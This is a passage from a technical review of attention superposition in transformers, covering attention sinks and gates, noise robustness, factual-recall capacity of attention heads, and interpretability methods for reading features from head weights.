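| 350M | 0.0103 | 0.0084 | 0.0089 |

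Wang concludes that the sink provides almost all the benefit in the smallest models, and that filtering by the gate contributes about as much as the sink in the largest. The comparison at 350M is uncertain because the sink's gains in the three seeds were 0.001, 0.027 and 0.003 nats, so one seed accounts for most of the average. The evidence that a gate adds something is stronger, since both gates improved on the sink in all three seeds. But the gains are small at every size, and at 124M the differences in accuracy on two standard benchmarks were within the variation between seeds.

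All four model sizes have heads of width 64, while the residual stream widens from 384 to 1,024 dimensions. The gate's growing benefit is what we would expect if larger models pass more features through heads of the same width. But the larger models also have more layers and more training data, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

The learned sink received more of the attention in larger models, from 12 percent at 10M parameters to 53 percent at 350M, although its benefit didn't grow steadily with size. In gpt-oss-20b, the share was 34 percent in layers that attend to the full context and 48 percent in layers that attend only to nearby tokens. Wang suggests that larger models without a learned sink are better at using the first token as a sink, so they gain less from adding a learned one.

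It's less clear that the gates remove interference specifically. When Wang applied the length gate to the attention weights, which still had to sum to one, the benefit disappeared and training left the gate almost fully open. This suggests the models use a gate to remove content and not just to move attention elsewhere. But token identity explained 77 to 81 percent of the variation in the gate values at 124M. The gates reduced punctuation and words such as "the" and "and" most strongly, which looks more like a general rule about uninformative tokens than detection of noise in particular values. Wang also acknowledges that the loss can't be used to separate the benefit of removing interference from other benefits of shrinking a head's output.

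### Adding noise to the values

To test robustness directly, Wang added noise to the values of trained models, corrupting only the shortest values for each head and text because a filter should reject those. The dose is the length of the added noise as a fraction of the head's median value length.

The increase in loss depended heavily on the kind of noise. In the ordinary model at 124M, with half the values corrupted at a dose of 0.4, Gaussian noise raised the loss by 0.032 nats, while noise of equal size in the direction of a real value from another text raised it by 0.48 nats. A likely reason is that Gaussian noise spreads evenly over 64 dimensions, so little of it lies along any one feature, while a real value is concentrated along features that later layers use.

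However, averaging may explain part of the difference. Gaussian noise is independent at each token and partly cancels in the head's output, but values from the same head may share components that add up. Consistent with this, noise along a single random direction shared by all the corrupted values raised the loss by 0.10 nats, three times as much as independent Gaussian noise. The difference was also smaller in six Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, where feature-like noise raised the loss one and a half to three times as much as Gaussian noise at doses up to 0.8.

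A model can become more robust by attending less to corrupted values or by suppressing them after attending to them. These are the results at 124M for feature-like noise in the shortest quarter of the values:

| Design | Attention on corrupted values | Loss increase, dose 0.2 | Dose 0.4 | Dose 0.8 | Dose 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36% | 0.018 | 0.110 | 2.63 | 4.95 |
| Learned sink | 20% | 0.005 | 0.021 | 0.13 | 3.16 |
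| Length gate | 44% | 0.004 | 0.042 | 4.40 | 6.82 |
| Projection gate | 22% | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.26 | 1.89 |
| Sink and projection gate | 19% | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.18 | 1.77 |

The learned sink reduces the attention that falls on corrupted values. It doesn't filter the values themselves, so any attention they still receive passes on their noise, and at a dose of 1.6 the loss rises by more than 3 nats. The length gate suppresses values whose length is below a threshold. The model with this gate attends to corrupted values even more than the ordinary model does, but its loss rises much less at low doses. At a dose of 0.8 it does worse than the ordinary model, because the noise is long enough to lift a corrupted value over the threshold.

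The projection gate handles large doses better, but noise can also open it by pointing in the direction the gate responds to. When half the values were corrupted at a dose of 0.8, noise along the gate's direction raised this model's loss by 4.8 nats, compared with 0.29 nats for noise along a random shared direction.

The test probably exaggerates how much ordinary models are harmed by their normal level of interference. Their attention sink depends on a short value vector at the first token, which is likely to be among those the experiment corrupts. Adding noise to that vector makes the head output something when it should output almost nothing. A model with a learned sink doesn't have this weakness, since the experiment leaves the sink's value at zero. The test also uses one seed for each design and doesn't corrupt the longer value vectors, which are more likely to hold the content a head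 is supposed to copy.

### Facts in the value-output weights

A head can also supply content that isn't in the text. To complete "The capital of France is", the model has to get "Paris" from its weights, and the value-output matrix $W_O W_V$ can store such facts. Interference then comes from the other stored facts as well as from other features of the attended token.

Nichani and colleagues study a task where each text contains one subject and one relation among unrelated tokens, and a one-layer transformer has to give the answer. Their construction without an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately after attention, works as follows:

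1. Each head attends only to the subjects and relations assigned to it and ignores everything else.
2. Its value-output matrix maps a subject to the sum of all its answers. "France" gives Paris, the French president and so on. A relation likewise gives the sum of all its possible answers, so "capital" gives Paris, Rome and every other capital.
3. The layer adds the results. Paris occurs in both sums and so gets twice the score of an answer that occurs in only one.

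Each sum contains many answers, whose directions overlap. For the correct answer to stand out among $R$ relations with at most $D$ possible answers each, the residual stream must be wider than both $R$ and $D$, up to logarithmic factors. A head can store only about as many subjects and relations as it has dimensions, because their values otherwise overlap too much. For $S$ subjects, the total width of all heads must therefore be at least about $S + R$. With 1,000 subjects and 50 relations, storing all 50,000 facts takes about 17 heads of width 64, before logarithmic factors.

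When each relation has no more possible answers than there are relations, the number of facts a transformer can store can grow in proportion to its number of attention parameters, up to logarithmic factors. Nichani and colleagues also prove that no design can store the facts in many fewer bits. In their experiments, the number of facts that trained transformers could recall with 99 percent accuracy grew linearly with the total number of parameters. Attention and MLP parameters could replace each other as long as the attention layer was large enough to find the subject and the relation.

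Such a model can also give wrong answers for reasons other than interference. Nichani and colleagues show that a simplified model first learns to answer from the relation alone, so at that stage it answers a question about France's capital with some country's capital, not necessarily Paris. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) studies how the choice of training algorithm changes this learning sequence. The 2024 capacity proofs concern constructed weights, but *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) found that ordinary gradient training of a one-layer transformer with an MLP can also reach the optimal growth rate in some settings.

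Later work has made the capacity of a single matrix much more precise. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, derive a formula for matrices of limited rank, which fits a head because its value-output matrix has rank at most $d_{head}$. For $p$ random associations in a large model, the limit is

$$p \ln p = \alpha(\kappa)\, d_{model}^2, \qquad \kappa = \frac{d_{head}}{d_{model}}.$$

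The factor $\alpha$ is 0.5 at full rank, 0.31 at a quarter of full rank and about 0.056 for a head of width 128 in a stream of width 4,096. Such a head could store about 83,000 associations, compared with 630,000 for an unrestricted matrix. The head has 3 percent of the full rank but 13 percent of the capacity, because the best low-rank matrix keeps the directions that contribute most. Giorlandino and colleagues prove that this many associations fit. Their proof that no more can fit covers only a simplified problem in which each input has its own set of competing answers.

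The simplest memory adds up all the key-value products. The scores of its correct answers vary widely, so some fall below the score of a wrong answer. The best matrix raises every correct score just above the highest wrong one and leaves the spread of the wrong scores almost unchanged, which increases the limit on $p \ln p$ fourfold. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* reaches the same limit for full-rank matrices with an explicit construction that uses most dimensions for the simple sum and reserves a few to correct the associations that fail.

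All these capacities require only that the right answer scores highest. That is enough if the model chooses its next token immediately, but a later layer that takes the output vector as input also receives the noise in it.

The facts can also be stored in the embeddings instead of the value-output weights. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) let the model learn its embeddings and show that a subject's embedding can hold all its answers, with a separate block for each relation. With $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, $R$ heads of width $6\log N$ are enough, because each head only has to copy out one block. The total parameter count is similar, but most of the parameters are in the embeddings.

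Ravfogel and colleagues found that transformers trained with an MLP learned to use it as a selector of this kind. When they froze the MLP and gave the subjects new embeddings for a new set of facts, the MLP retrieved the new answers without further training. Real models often split a name into several tokens, so the researchers expect that any such structure might form in the middle layers instead of the embeddings.

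### Do later layers clean up the noise?

An MLP could remove some of a head's errors because its nonlinear function can act as a threshold. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, tested how much this helps when attention must find a key among irrelevant tokens and pass it to an MLP that stores the matching fact. The largest error in the attention output grew with the number of irrelevant tokens. The MLP stored every fact once each correct answer scored slightly higher than its competitors for a clean key, but the complete transformer remained inaccurate until that margin was large enough to outweigh the errors from attention. Garcia and colleagues show that if those errors stay below a fixed bound, $F$ facts still need only about $F \log F$ MLP parameters, which is the optimal growth rate.

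Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for signs of such correction in six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They took the residual stream of one token at an early layer, rotated it slightly towards a chosen direction and measured the change near the end of the model. Small rotations had almost no effect, and the effect became large only beyond a certain angle.

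A model that corrects interference should suppress arbitrary disturbances more strongly than real features. The experiment therefore compared single candidate features with mixtures of two. One candidate, for example, was the average difference between sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Let $x$ and $y$ be the amounts of two directions in the disturbance, in units where either direction alone has a large effect at 1. The results closely fit the rule that a mixture has a large effect when

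$$x^p + y^p = 1.$$

When $p = 2$, only the total length matters, so a mixture of two directions is as disruptive as either direction alone, whereas a mixture has to be longer to have the same effect when $p > 2$. With $p = 2$, a model can't favour more directions than it has dimensions, so correction that protects features in superposition needs $p > 2$.

The median $p$ was 2.30 for directions from contrasting sentences and 2.19 for directions from a sparse autoencoder. It was 2.02 for both random directions and average differences between unrelated texts. The result for contrasting sentences held in all six models and for disturbances at several layers.

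The effect is small, though. At $p = 2.3$, an equal mixture has to be about 5 percent longer than a single direction. The true effect could be larger, because the candidates are imperfect estimates of the model's features. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions but between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions that overlapped with them by about 0.8. At $p = 3$, the mixture would have to be 12 percent longer.

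Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that the models may not be correcting errors in the way superposition theory predicts. Resistance to small disturbances could be general robustness, or later layers might push unusual vectors back towards the region that normal text occupies. A high $p$ also isn't enough to identify a feature, since preliminary searches for directions with the highest $p$ turned up some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

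If the feature-specific explanation is right, later layers should remove interference best when it consists of small contributions from many features. They should be much worse at removing a single wrong feature that a head has copied at nearly full strength, because that feature looks the same as a correct one. Wang's finding that feature-like noise does more damage than Gaussian noise fits this prediction, although averaging inside the heads may explain some of the difference.

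## Do heads in real language models hold overlapping features?

Many heads in trained language models have several roles, and one attempt to split attention layers into simpler units worked much better when each unit could use more than one head. Both findings fit the attention superposition hypothesis, but they also have other explanations, and neither shows how crowded the features are inside a single head. The few direct measurements inside heads have found some well-separated features and some that overlap heavily, though in the clearest case the overlap seems to help the head.

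### Where the hypothesis came from

Attention superposition began as a hypothesis about skip-trigrams, rules such as "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, predict C". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams were unusually common. To follow these rules, a model had to attend to the same earlier token but make different predictions depending on the current token, which a single head can't do. When there were more of these rules than heads, the models spread each rule over at least two heads.

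Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) gave a simpler explanation. If the rules all start with the same token, two heads can handle many of them without error, because one can cancel the other's wrong predictions. Trained models divided the work less neatly, with each head handling some of the rules, but the task does not require interference. Anthropic was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the right description.

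The OV-coherent toy model was a response to this result. Its current token is always the same, and the right answer depends on which two of four signal tokens appeared earlier. The two heads learn to rank the signals in opposite orders, and each attends to the highest-ranked signal present. One head's order is 2, 3, 4, 1 and the other's is 1, 4, 3, 2. Each head raises the scores of the answers that fit the token it found, and only the right answer's score is raised by both. This task doesn't require superposition either, even though there are ten possible pairs of signals and only two heads. A single head of width four can solve it by attending to both signals equally and adding their contributions.

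In January 2024, Anthropic described a toy model that does resemble the one from 2022. It starts with five attention units, each with its own attention pattern $A_i$ and its own value-output matrix $B_i$. A learned 2 × 5 matrix $M$ mixes the five patterns into two heads and mixes the five value-output matrices in the same way. If $X$ holds the residual streams, with one row per token, the two heads together produce

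$$\sum_i \sum_j (M^\top M)_{ij}\; A_i X B_j.$$

Only the terms with $i = j$ are wanted. Every other term moves the content of unit $j$ along the attention pattern of unit $i$, and its size depends on how much the two units overlap in $M$. The learned arrangement strongly resembled the geometry of the 2022 model when the value-output matrices were mostly zeros, but signs of superposition usually disappeared when the matrices were dense.

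This toy model limits the number of heads, and head width plays no role. The model is given its attention patterns instead of computing them from queries and keys, and it applies a ReLU to the result, which an ordinary attention layer doesn't do. It therefore shows how units could share heads, but it can't show whether features overlap within the dimensions of one head.

### Binding each feature to one head

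Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention* (April 2025), looked for the same effect in a real transformer with 18 layers. They present their results as preliminary, like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting. Their main tool, the multi-token transcoder, replaces an attention layer with a large number of simple features and works in three steps:

1. An encoder reads each token's residual stream and computes how strongly each feature is active there.
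2. Each feature moves its activity to other tokens along its own attention pattern, which is a learned weighted sum of the original heads' patterns.
3. A decoder converts the activity that arrives at each token into an output vector.

They trained transcoders with 100,000 features to reproduce the original output with as few active features as possible. Many of the features were easy to interpret. One, for example, attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s.

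Jermyn and colleagues then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head's pattern. To reach the same error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers considered this moderate evidence for attention superposition.

Redundant heads could explain part of the difference, but only if they aren't exact copies. If two heads always attended to the same tokens, a feature could use either one and its decoder could make up for the missing output, so the restriction wouldn't worsen the fit. But if two induction heads have slightly different attention patterns, an average of the two may fit their combined output better than either does alone. The induction features did rely mainly on known induction heads, and several of these features often had nearly identical mixtures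 of heads.

The counting method also favours features that combine heads. Suppose one head copies "plural" from the previous word, another copies it from the start of the sentence, and both write it in the same direction. A transcoder can represent both with one feature, while the restricted version needs two, even if neither head is crowded.

The restricted version may also have been harder to train, because each feature has to be assigned to a single head. Jermyn and colleagues had earlier suspected poor optimization when they tried to replace an attention layer with a much wider layer of complete heads and got messy results, though some of the heads were interpretable.

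Attention between unrelated tokens is harder to explain by redundancy. If a head attends to brackets in some texts and to surnames in others, a feature tied to that head gets both patterns, while a mixture of heads can weaken the unwanted one. This is good evidence that some heads have several roles, but a head can have them without superposition.

The same researchers also looked for representations shared across layers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors of layer 4, of layer 10, and of both layers together. At equal error, the joint autoencoder needed roughly half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. They consider this significant evidence for attention representations that span layers.

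But repeated features would also produce a factor of two. If the value vectors in both layers contain the same ten features, two separate autoencoders give a total of twenty and a joint one gives ten. Repetition is likely because the residual stream carries features from layer 4 on to layer 10, and because the researchers chose these two layers for their clear induction heads. The result suggests that the two layers read similar content, but it doesn't show whether they jointly carry out one behaviour.

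### Counting the heads behind each unit

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the replacement units their own query-key matrices. Its method, low-rank sparse attention, replaces a layer's heads with thousands of units that each copy a single number and write it in a single direction. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads of a layer, and only the 64 most active contribute at each token. Units share query-key matrices in groups of 64, so their attention patterns aren't independent.

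After training, He and colleagues calculated how much each original head contributed to each unit's output and counted the heads needed to account for 90 percent of it. In Pythia-160M, about half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and the remaining eighth needed more. By this breakdown, about half of the units are spread over several heads, but the figure in the paper's main text is about 25 percent. The share also depends on the threshold, since a unit that gets 88 percent of its output from one head still counts as spread over several heads.

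One of the paper's examples looks more like redundancy than superposition. It is a unit that continues repeated sequences in which the next word is "you", and it draws almost equally on two heads in the same layer. Both are induction heads, so the unit may simply combine two heads that do similar jobs.

A broad function can also inflate the count. An induction head can copy almost any token, but each replacement unit writes in only one direction, so the method has to split this one ability into many units, such as "induction for *you*" and "induction for last names". If two similar induction heads both contribute to the copying, each of these units may count as spread over two heads.

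In a comparison of training methods, this kind of replacement fit well but left 11.3 percent of the variance in the attention output unexplained. When He and colleagues fixed the query-key matrices to those of the original heads, so that every unit had to use one original head's attention pattern, the unexplained share rose only to 12.4 percent. This suggests that single heads' patterns are adequate for most of the output. It doesn't necessarily contradict the much larger difference that Jermyn and colleagues found, because they compared the number of active features at equal error, and a small reduction in error can require many more features.

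We also can't infer how many features the heads hold from the number of units, because the researchers chose that number and most of the units turned out to be inactive. Pythia-160M has 12 heads of width 64 per layer, or 768 dimensions, so 6,000 units amount to about eight per dimension. The replacement for Llama-3.1-8B has the same ratio, with about 32,000 units for 32 heads of width 128.

### Heads with several roles

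Another way to study superposition is to look at everything a head does across a wide range of text. He and colleagues cite successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2" but also help with acronyms, copying and comparing numbers. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for finding the different roles a head plays and uses it on heads from Anthropic's commercial model Claude Haiku 3.5.

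One of these heads helps to work out how long a line of text is by attending from each line break to an earlier one. On ordinary text, it also joins the parts of long words that the tokenizer has split, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the parts of split years, such as "1" and "776". The head's queries, keys and outputs form a separate cluster for each of these three roles. Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, but they haven't determined whether it uses superposition, which a head wouldn't need for only three roles.

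A second head may have only one role, though it looks polysemantic. Earlier work found that it selects the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. In other texts, it also finds the right label for a sentiment or the right speaker in a dialogue. Different features are active in each case, so counting pairs of interacting features would suggest many separate roles. But the queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud, and in every example the head copies content that the model is about to repeat. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single broad function, though they have examined only a handful of examples and aren't fully convinced.

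This head provides the clearest evidence of feature overlap within an attention head of a commercial model. Features for different kinds of relevant content are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the key projection maps them close together. If the head serves to find relevant content of any kind, this overlap is useful because one query can match all of it. High overlap between two features in a head is therefore not enough to show harmful interference.

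A third head shows how far a learned projection can depart from a random one. In sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, it picks out the city that doesn't belong. The head attended most from the country's name to the foreign city in 98 percent of 185 test sentences. With the average query and key subtracted, a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a similarity of 0.17. A random projection would add noise to that figure but wouldn't make it consistently negative.

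The same head also shows that attention to a seemingly unrelated word isn't necessarily a failed retrieval. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied features related to Zambia onto that "a", and the later head was responding to the mismatch between the two countries. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08.

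Luger and colleagues are more cautious about attention superposition than Jermyn and colleagues were, although three researchers worked on both papers. In 2025, Jermyn and colleagues had become more confident that superposition exists across heads and layers. In 2026, Luger and colleagues still suspect that some units are spread over several heads, but write that "we have no confirmed example in a real LLM". They would like to find a behaviour that makes little sense in any one head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. They are also unsure whether the toy models capture anything that happens in real heads.

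### Measurements inside single heads

Work being spread across several heads is only indirect evidence about how crowded features are within one head. Dividing work between heads can even reduce crowding, as Adler found for stored relations.

Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence by measuring how many dimensions features occupy in heads of Llama-3.1-8B. In heads that pick out items of a requested category from a list, each of five categories, such as fruits or animals, took up a single dimension. In heads that answer questions such as "Which box is the jam in?" after a list of objects and boxes, an object's place in the list took up two or three dimensions and its identity took up nine or ten. Together, place and identity take up at most 13 of the head's 128 dimensions, so they could fit without overlapping.

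When Lee and colleagues exchanged the category features of two tokens, only part of the attention moved with them. The heads must therefore also use features that the method hadn't found, so most of the head isn't necessarily empty. The number of dimensions for identity didn't seem to depend on how many objects the prompts contained. If ten dimensions have to represent many more than ten objects, the objects' directions must overlap.

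Lee and colleagues also give an example in which the features for list position gave some of the score to one wrong box, and those for identity gave some to another. Softmax can hide mistakes like these if the right box still scores highest. But this is a single example, and something other than overlap could have caused it, such as a mistake in an earlier layer.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* offers some evidence against crowding. In the paper's toy model, where the features and the head train together, the features that matter to the head become perpendicular to all the others, even in a crowded residual stream. The paper also tests GPT-2 and Pythia-160M on sentences where the model has to identify who receives something. For each attended token, the researchers divided the gap between its score and the other tokens' average score among the head's 64 channels.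 In the Pythia heads they studied, one to four channels were usually enough to account for the whole gap. Randomly rotating the channels removed the pattern, so it isn't just a result of a few channels being much stronger than the rest.

This count can miss interference because it stops as soon as the chosen contributions add up to the total lead. If one channel contributes 3 and two others contribute 1 and −1, the count is one, since the other two cancel, even though each is a third the size of the first. The count also describes one pair of tokens at a time, while a head's load depends on all the features it uses across all texts. A head could use three channels for one pair and a different three for the next. Superposition works best when only a few of the many stored features are active at once, so a low count doesn't rule it out.

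He and colleagues' experiments suggest that heads do need their full width across a wide range of text. When they made the query-key matrices of their replacement units narrower than the original heads' 64 dimensions but kept the total number of parameters the same, the error rose sharply. This is consistent with a head that has filled its dimensions, but we can't tell from it whether the head holds 64 perpendicular features or several hundred overlapping ones.

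Crowding is easier to establish in small models with a known task. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to match images of handwritten characters with labels. The models had to learn 12,800 classes with a residual stream of width 64 and eight heads per layer, so the labels' directions can't all be perpendicular. On a test of what they had memorized, the models still chose the correct label from the two in the context 98.7 percent of the time. The heads in the second layer responded differently to individual examples, and they never put all their attention on the correct label. Singh and colleagues suspect that the heads store the image-label pairs in superposition, but their evidence is preliminary. The task is also easy in one respect, because the context contains only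 two labels to choose between.

None of these studies reports the load inside a head of a production-scale model, or how often interference makes such a head retrieve the wrong content. The 98 percent success rate from Claude Haiku 3.5 comes closest, but it covers one behaviour in short, artificial sentences, and the researchers didn't trace the remaining errors to overlapping features. Measuring the load would require a nearly complete list of the features that affect a head's queries, keys or values. To show that overlap causes errors, researchers would then have to activate overlapping features while keeping the right answer the same, and test whether the head's attention or output gets worse.

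## What does interference mean for reading features out of a model?

A researcher who inspects a head's weights will find that some interactions between features serve no purpose in the model. These interactions are by-products of overlap and can be as large as the useful ones. Methods that also use the model's behavior on text can filter out many of them, but most of these methods become less reliable when a head holds more features than it has dimensions.

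### Large weights without a purpose

The obvious way to read a head's query-key side is to take a list of feature directions and multiply every pair through $W_Q^\top W_K$. Each entry in the resulting table is the score between a feature at the attending token and a feature at the attended token.

Suppose features A, B and C are perpendicular in the residual stream, but a head of width 2 has to match each of them with itself. It uses the same vector for a feature's query and key: $(2, 0)$ for A, $(0, 2)$ for B and $(0.71, 0.71)$ for C. Before scaling, the table is:

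| Query feature | Key A | Key B | Key C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 1.41 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 1.41 |
| C | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

Only the diagonal entries are intended. The four entries of 1.41 come from overlap, yet they are larger than the intended entry for C. A researcher who kept only the entries above 1.2 would keep all four and discard the intended entry for C.

Whether the by-products do harm depends on which features occur together, and the table doesn't show that. If A and B occur only in program code and C only in French prose, the four entries never affect a score, and the head matches C correctly. If all three features occur in the same text, a query for C attends to A or B instead.

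Large by-products may even be most common between features that never occur together, because training does little to prevent overlaps that never cause an error. Olah and colleagues trained a toy network on two sets of 100 features that never occurred together. The weights between the two sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative.

Another of their toy networks had to compute 128 outputs from 128 input features through only 16 dimensions. About 200 of the 16,384 possible connections were intended. The intended and unintended weights overlapped strongly in size, so a weight's size was a poor guide to whether it was intended. These networks have no attention, but a query-key table has the same kind of bottleneck.

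Olah and colleagues consider two ways to define an interference weight. One is to compare each weight with an ideal value, roughly the one it would have if features didn't have to share dimensions. The other is to remove the weight and measure how much the model's loss rises, counting the weight as interference if its removal doesn't raise the loss.

The definitions can give different results for helpful connections between related features, such as the one between "December" and "Christmas" in the networks of Prieto and colleagues. A model with unlimited dimensions wouldn't need that connection, so it counts as interference by the first definition. But removing it raises the loss, so it counts as useful by the second. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) makes a related distinction between incidental interference and structural interference, which occurs because the concepts are related. The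 loss definition seems more useful for explaining what the model does, because it keeps any overlap that lowers the loss.

Tables built from weights can still make good predictions. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) computed these tables for two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, using sparse autoencoder features from one layer and the heads of the next. They applied softmax to each row of the table, as if every feature in the dictionary were a competing token. They flagged query features that gave over 95 percent of this simulated attention to ten key features. They also flagged key features that received, on average, more than 25 percent from each of their ten strongest query features.

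To test the flagged features, Liu and Deng removed each one from a text where it was highly active. For comparison, they removed an unflagged feature that was active at the same position and had a direction vector of the same length. Removing a flagged query feature typically changed attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing its comparison feature, depending on the model and layer, and removing a flagged key feature changed it 9 to 37 times as much.

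These effects are large, so the tables identify features that can steer attention. But an interference weight also changes attention when its features are active, and the test didn't measure whether the change helped the model. The test also removed whole features, so it can't confirm individual entries in the tables.

### When do singular vectors match features?

A head's singular vectors don't require a list of features in advance. The score before scaling is the sum of what their channels contribute:

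$$\sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j).$$

Channel $k$ has strength $\sigma_k$ and reads direction $u_k$ from the attending token and direction $v_k$ from the attended token. If each channel matched one pair of features, a researcher could read the features directly from the weights.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* proves that when a head has to recognize only one pair of features, and all the features are spread evenly over the residual stream, the best solution has a single channel that lines up exactly with the pair. In a toy model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, 20 pairs each got their own channel.

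The 20 pairs all had different target scores, which makes alignment easier. Equally important pairs can share channels in any rotated combination without changing the matrix. In the example with A, B and C, the two channels have strengths 5 and 4. The stronger one mixes all three features, with a cosine similarity of 0.63 to A, 0.63 to B and 0.45 to C. The weaker one is the difference between A and B. If we lengthen A's vector from 2 to 3, one channel aligns mostly with A (similarity 0.97) and the other with B (0.94). C still has no channel of its own, with a similarity of at most 0.30 to either.

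Features in real models are also spread unevenly. The paper measured this unevenness for sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2, then distorted the toy model's features over the same range. The average similarity between features and channels stayed above 0.75. A similarity of 0.75 means an angle of 41 degrees, which is small enough to suggest what a channel responds to but too large to recover the feature accurately.

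When a toy head has more pairs of features than dimensions, the surplus pairs, which have the lowest target scores, fall mainly on the weakest channel. In a head of width 5 with ten pairs, about six end up on that channel. A channel multiplies one number from the query by one number from the key, so it can use positive and negative values to separate two groups of pairs, but it can't tell six pairs apart. As a result, a query feature from one pair can match a key feature from another.

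For an overloaded head, a researcher could therefore trust most of the strong channels but should expect mixtures of features in the weak ones. But in the Pythia heads that the paper examined, some of the weakest channels, measured by singular value, often made the largest contributions to the attention gap. This doesn't prove that those channels are crowded, but a researcher who ignored them would miss much of what the heads do.

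### Comparing matching and non-matching keys

The contrastive covariance method of Lee and colleagues looks for one chosen property, such as the category of an item in a list. It works with the queries and keys that a head produces on real prompts:

1. Collect many queries, each with one key that matches it on the chosen property and one that doesn't. Keep everything else the same as far as possible.
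2. Average the product $q k^\top$ over the matching pairs, and separately over the non-matching pairs.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. Interactions that don't depend on the chosen property cancel out.
4. Take the singular vectors of the difference, and keep as many as are needed to account for 99 percent of its squared size. These span the directions that the property uses in the queries and in the keys.

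An interaction between features that never occur in the prompts can't affect the averages, so the method avoids many of the irrelevant interactions in a full table of weights. But the subtraction doesn't remove anything that always accompanies the chosen property. If all the fruits in the prompts were also short words, the result could include word length.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on trained toy heads whose hidden variables they knew. It found the right number of dimensions for each variable as long as the two variables together needed fewer dimensions than the head had, but its estimates were wrong when they needed more. For example, if a head of width 8 keeps all the components of two six-component variables, their subspaces must share at least four dimensions, so an intervention on one variable also changes the other.

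Interventions worked well when the head had enough dimensions for the features. In a toy head, swapping both variables between two keys moved all the attention from one token to the other. In the language models that answered questions about objects in boxes, swapping both list position and object identity moved most of the attention, while swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect.

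Overlap also affects how the method splits an attention score between features. If the subspaces for list position and identity overlap, the split depends on which one is removed first. Lee and colleagues removed list position first, so the method attributes anything the two share to list position. The method also finds only the properties that a researcher has thought to test.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

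Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, instead explain the attention between two particular tokens in terms of all the features a dictionary can find there. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer and write each token's vector as a sum:

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a w_a + c + e_i.$$

Here $c$ is a constant bias vector and $e_i$ is the error, the part the dictionary doesn't capture. Substituting this expression for both tokens and multiplying out gives a contribution for every pair of features, plus terms that involve the bias and the errors. The researchers then sort the contributions by size.

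In one example, Claude Haiku 3.5 reads a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later repeats "Aunt Mary", and it predicts "Sue". In the heads responsible for this prediction, the feature for "Mary" at the current token interacts with the feature for "token after Mary" at "Sue". Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle interact with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", are not strong, so the two relations stay separate, at least for these features in this text.

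Kamath and colleagues confirmed several such explanations by changing features. In a similar text about "Aunt Sally", they removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys of 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

The contributions always add up to the full score because the error terms include whatever the features don't explain. The share that comes from pairs of features is therefore more informative than the total. Kamath and colleagues present case studies but no average for this share, so it's hard to judge how complete the method is across a model.

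Dictionary errors distort a score more than a single vector, because both the query and the key contain them. Suppose the dictionary captures 90 percent of what the head reads from each token. Pairs of features then account for 81 percent of the score ($0.9 \times 0.9$), the features of one token paired with the error of the other account for 18 percent, and the two errors together account for 1 percent. If the dictionary captures only 70 percent on each side, pairs of features account for 49 percent of the score.

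A dictionary that looks accurate overall can still miss the information a particular head uses. If the variance of a residual stream were spread evenly over its 4,096 dimensions, the 128 directions that a head reads for its keys would hold about 3 percent of the variance. An autoencoder that reproduces 95 percent of the variance could in principle miss all of that 3 percent. Kamath and colleagues tried to find out how a model recognized the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, but they couldn't trace the mechanism further because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

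A large contribution to a token's score also may not explain why the head attends to that token. If a pair of features adds 5 to every token's score, softmax gives the same weights as without it. Explaining the attention requires comparing the token's score with competing tokens' scores, but Kamath and colleagues can't yet find the important competing effects automatically. Breaking down the amount by which a token's score exceeds the average, as in the study of singular vectors, solves part of this problem.

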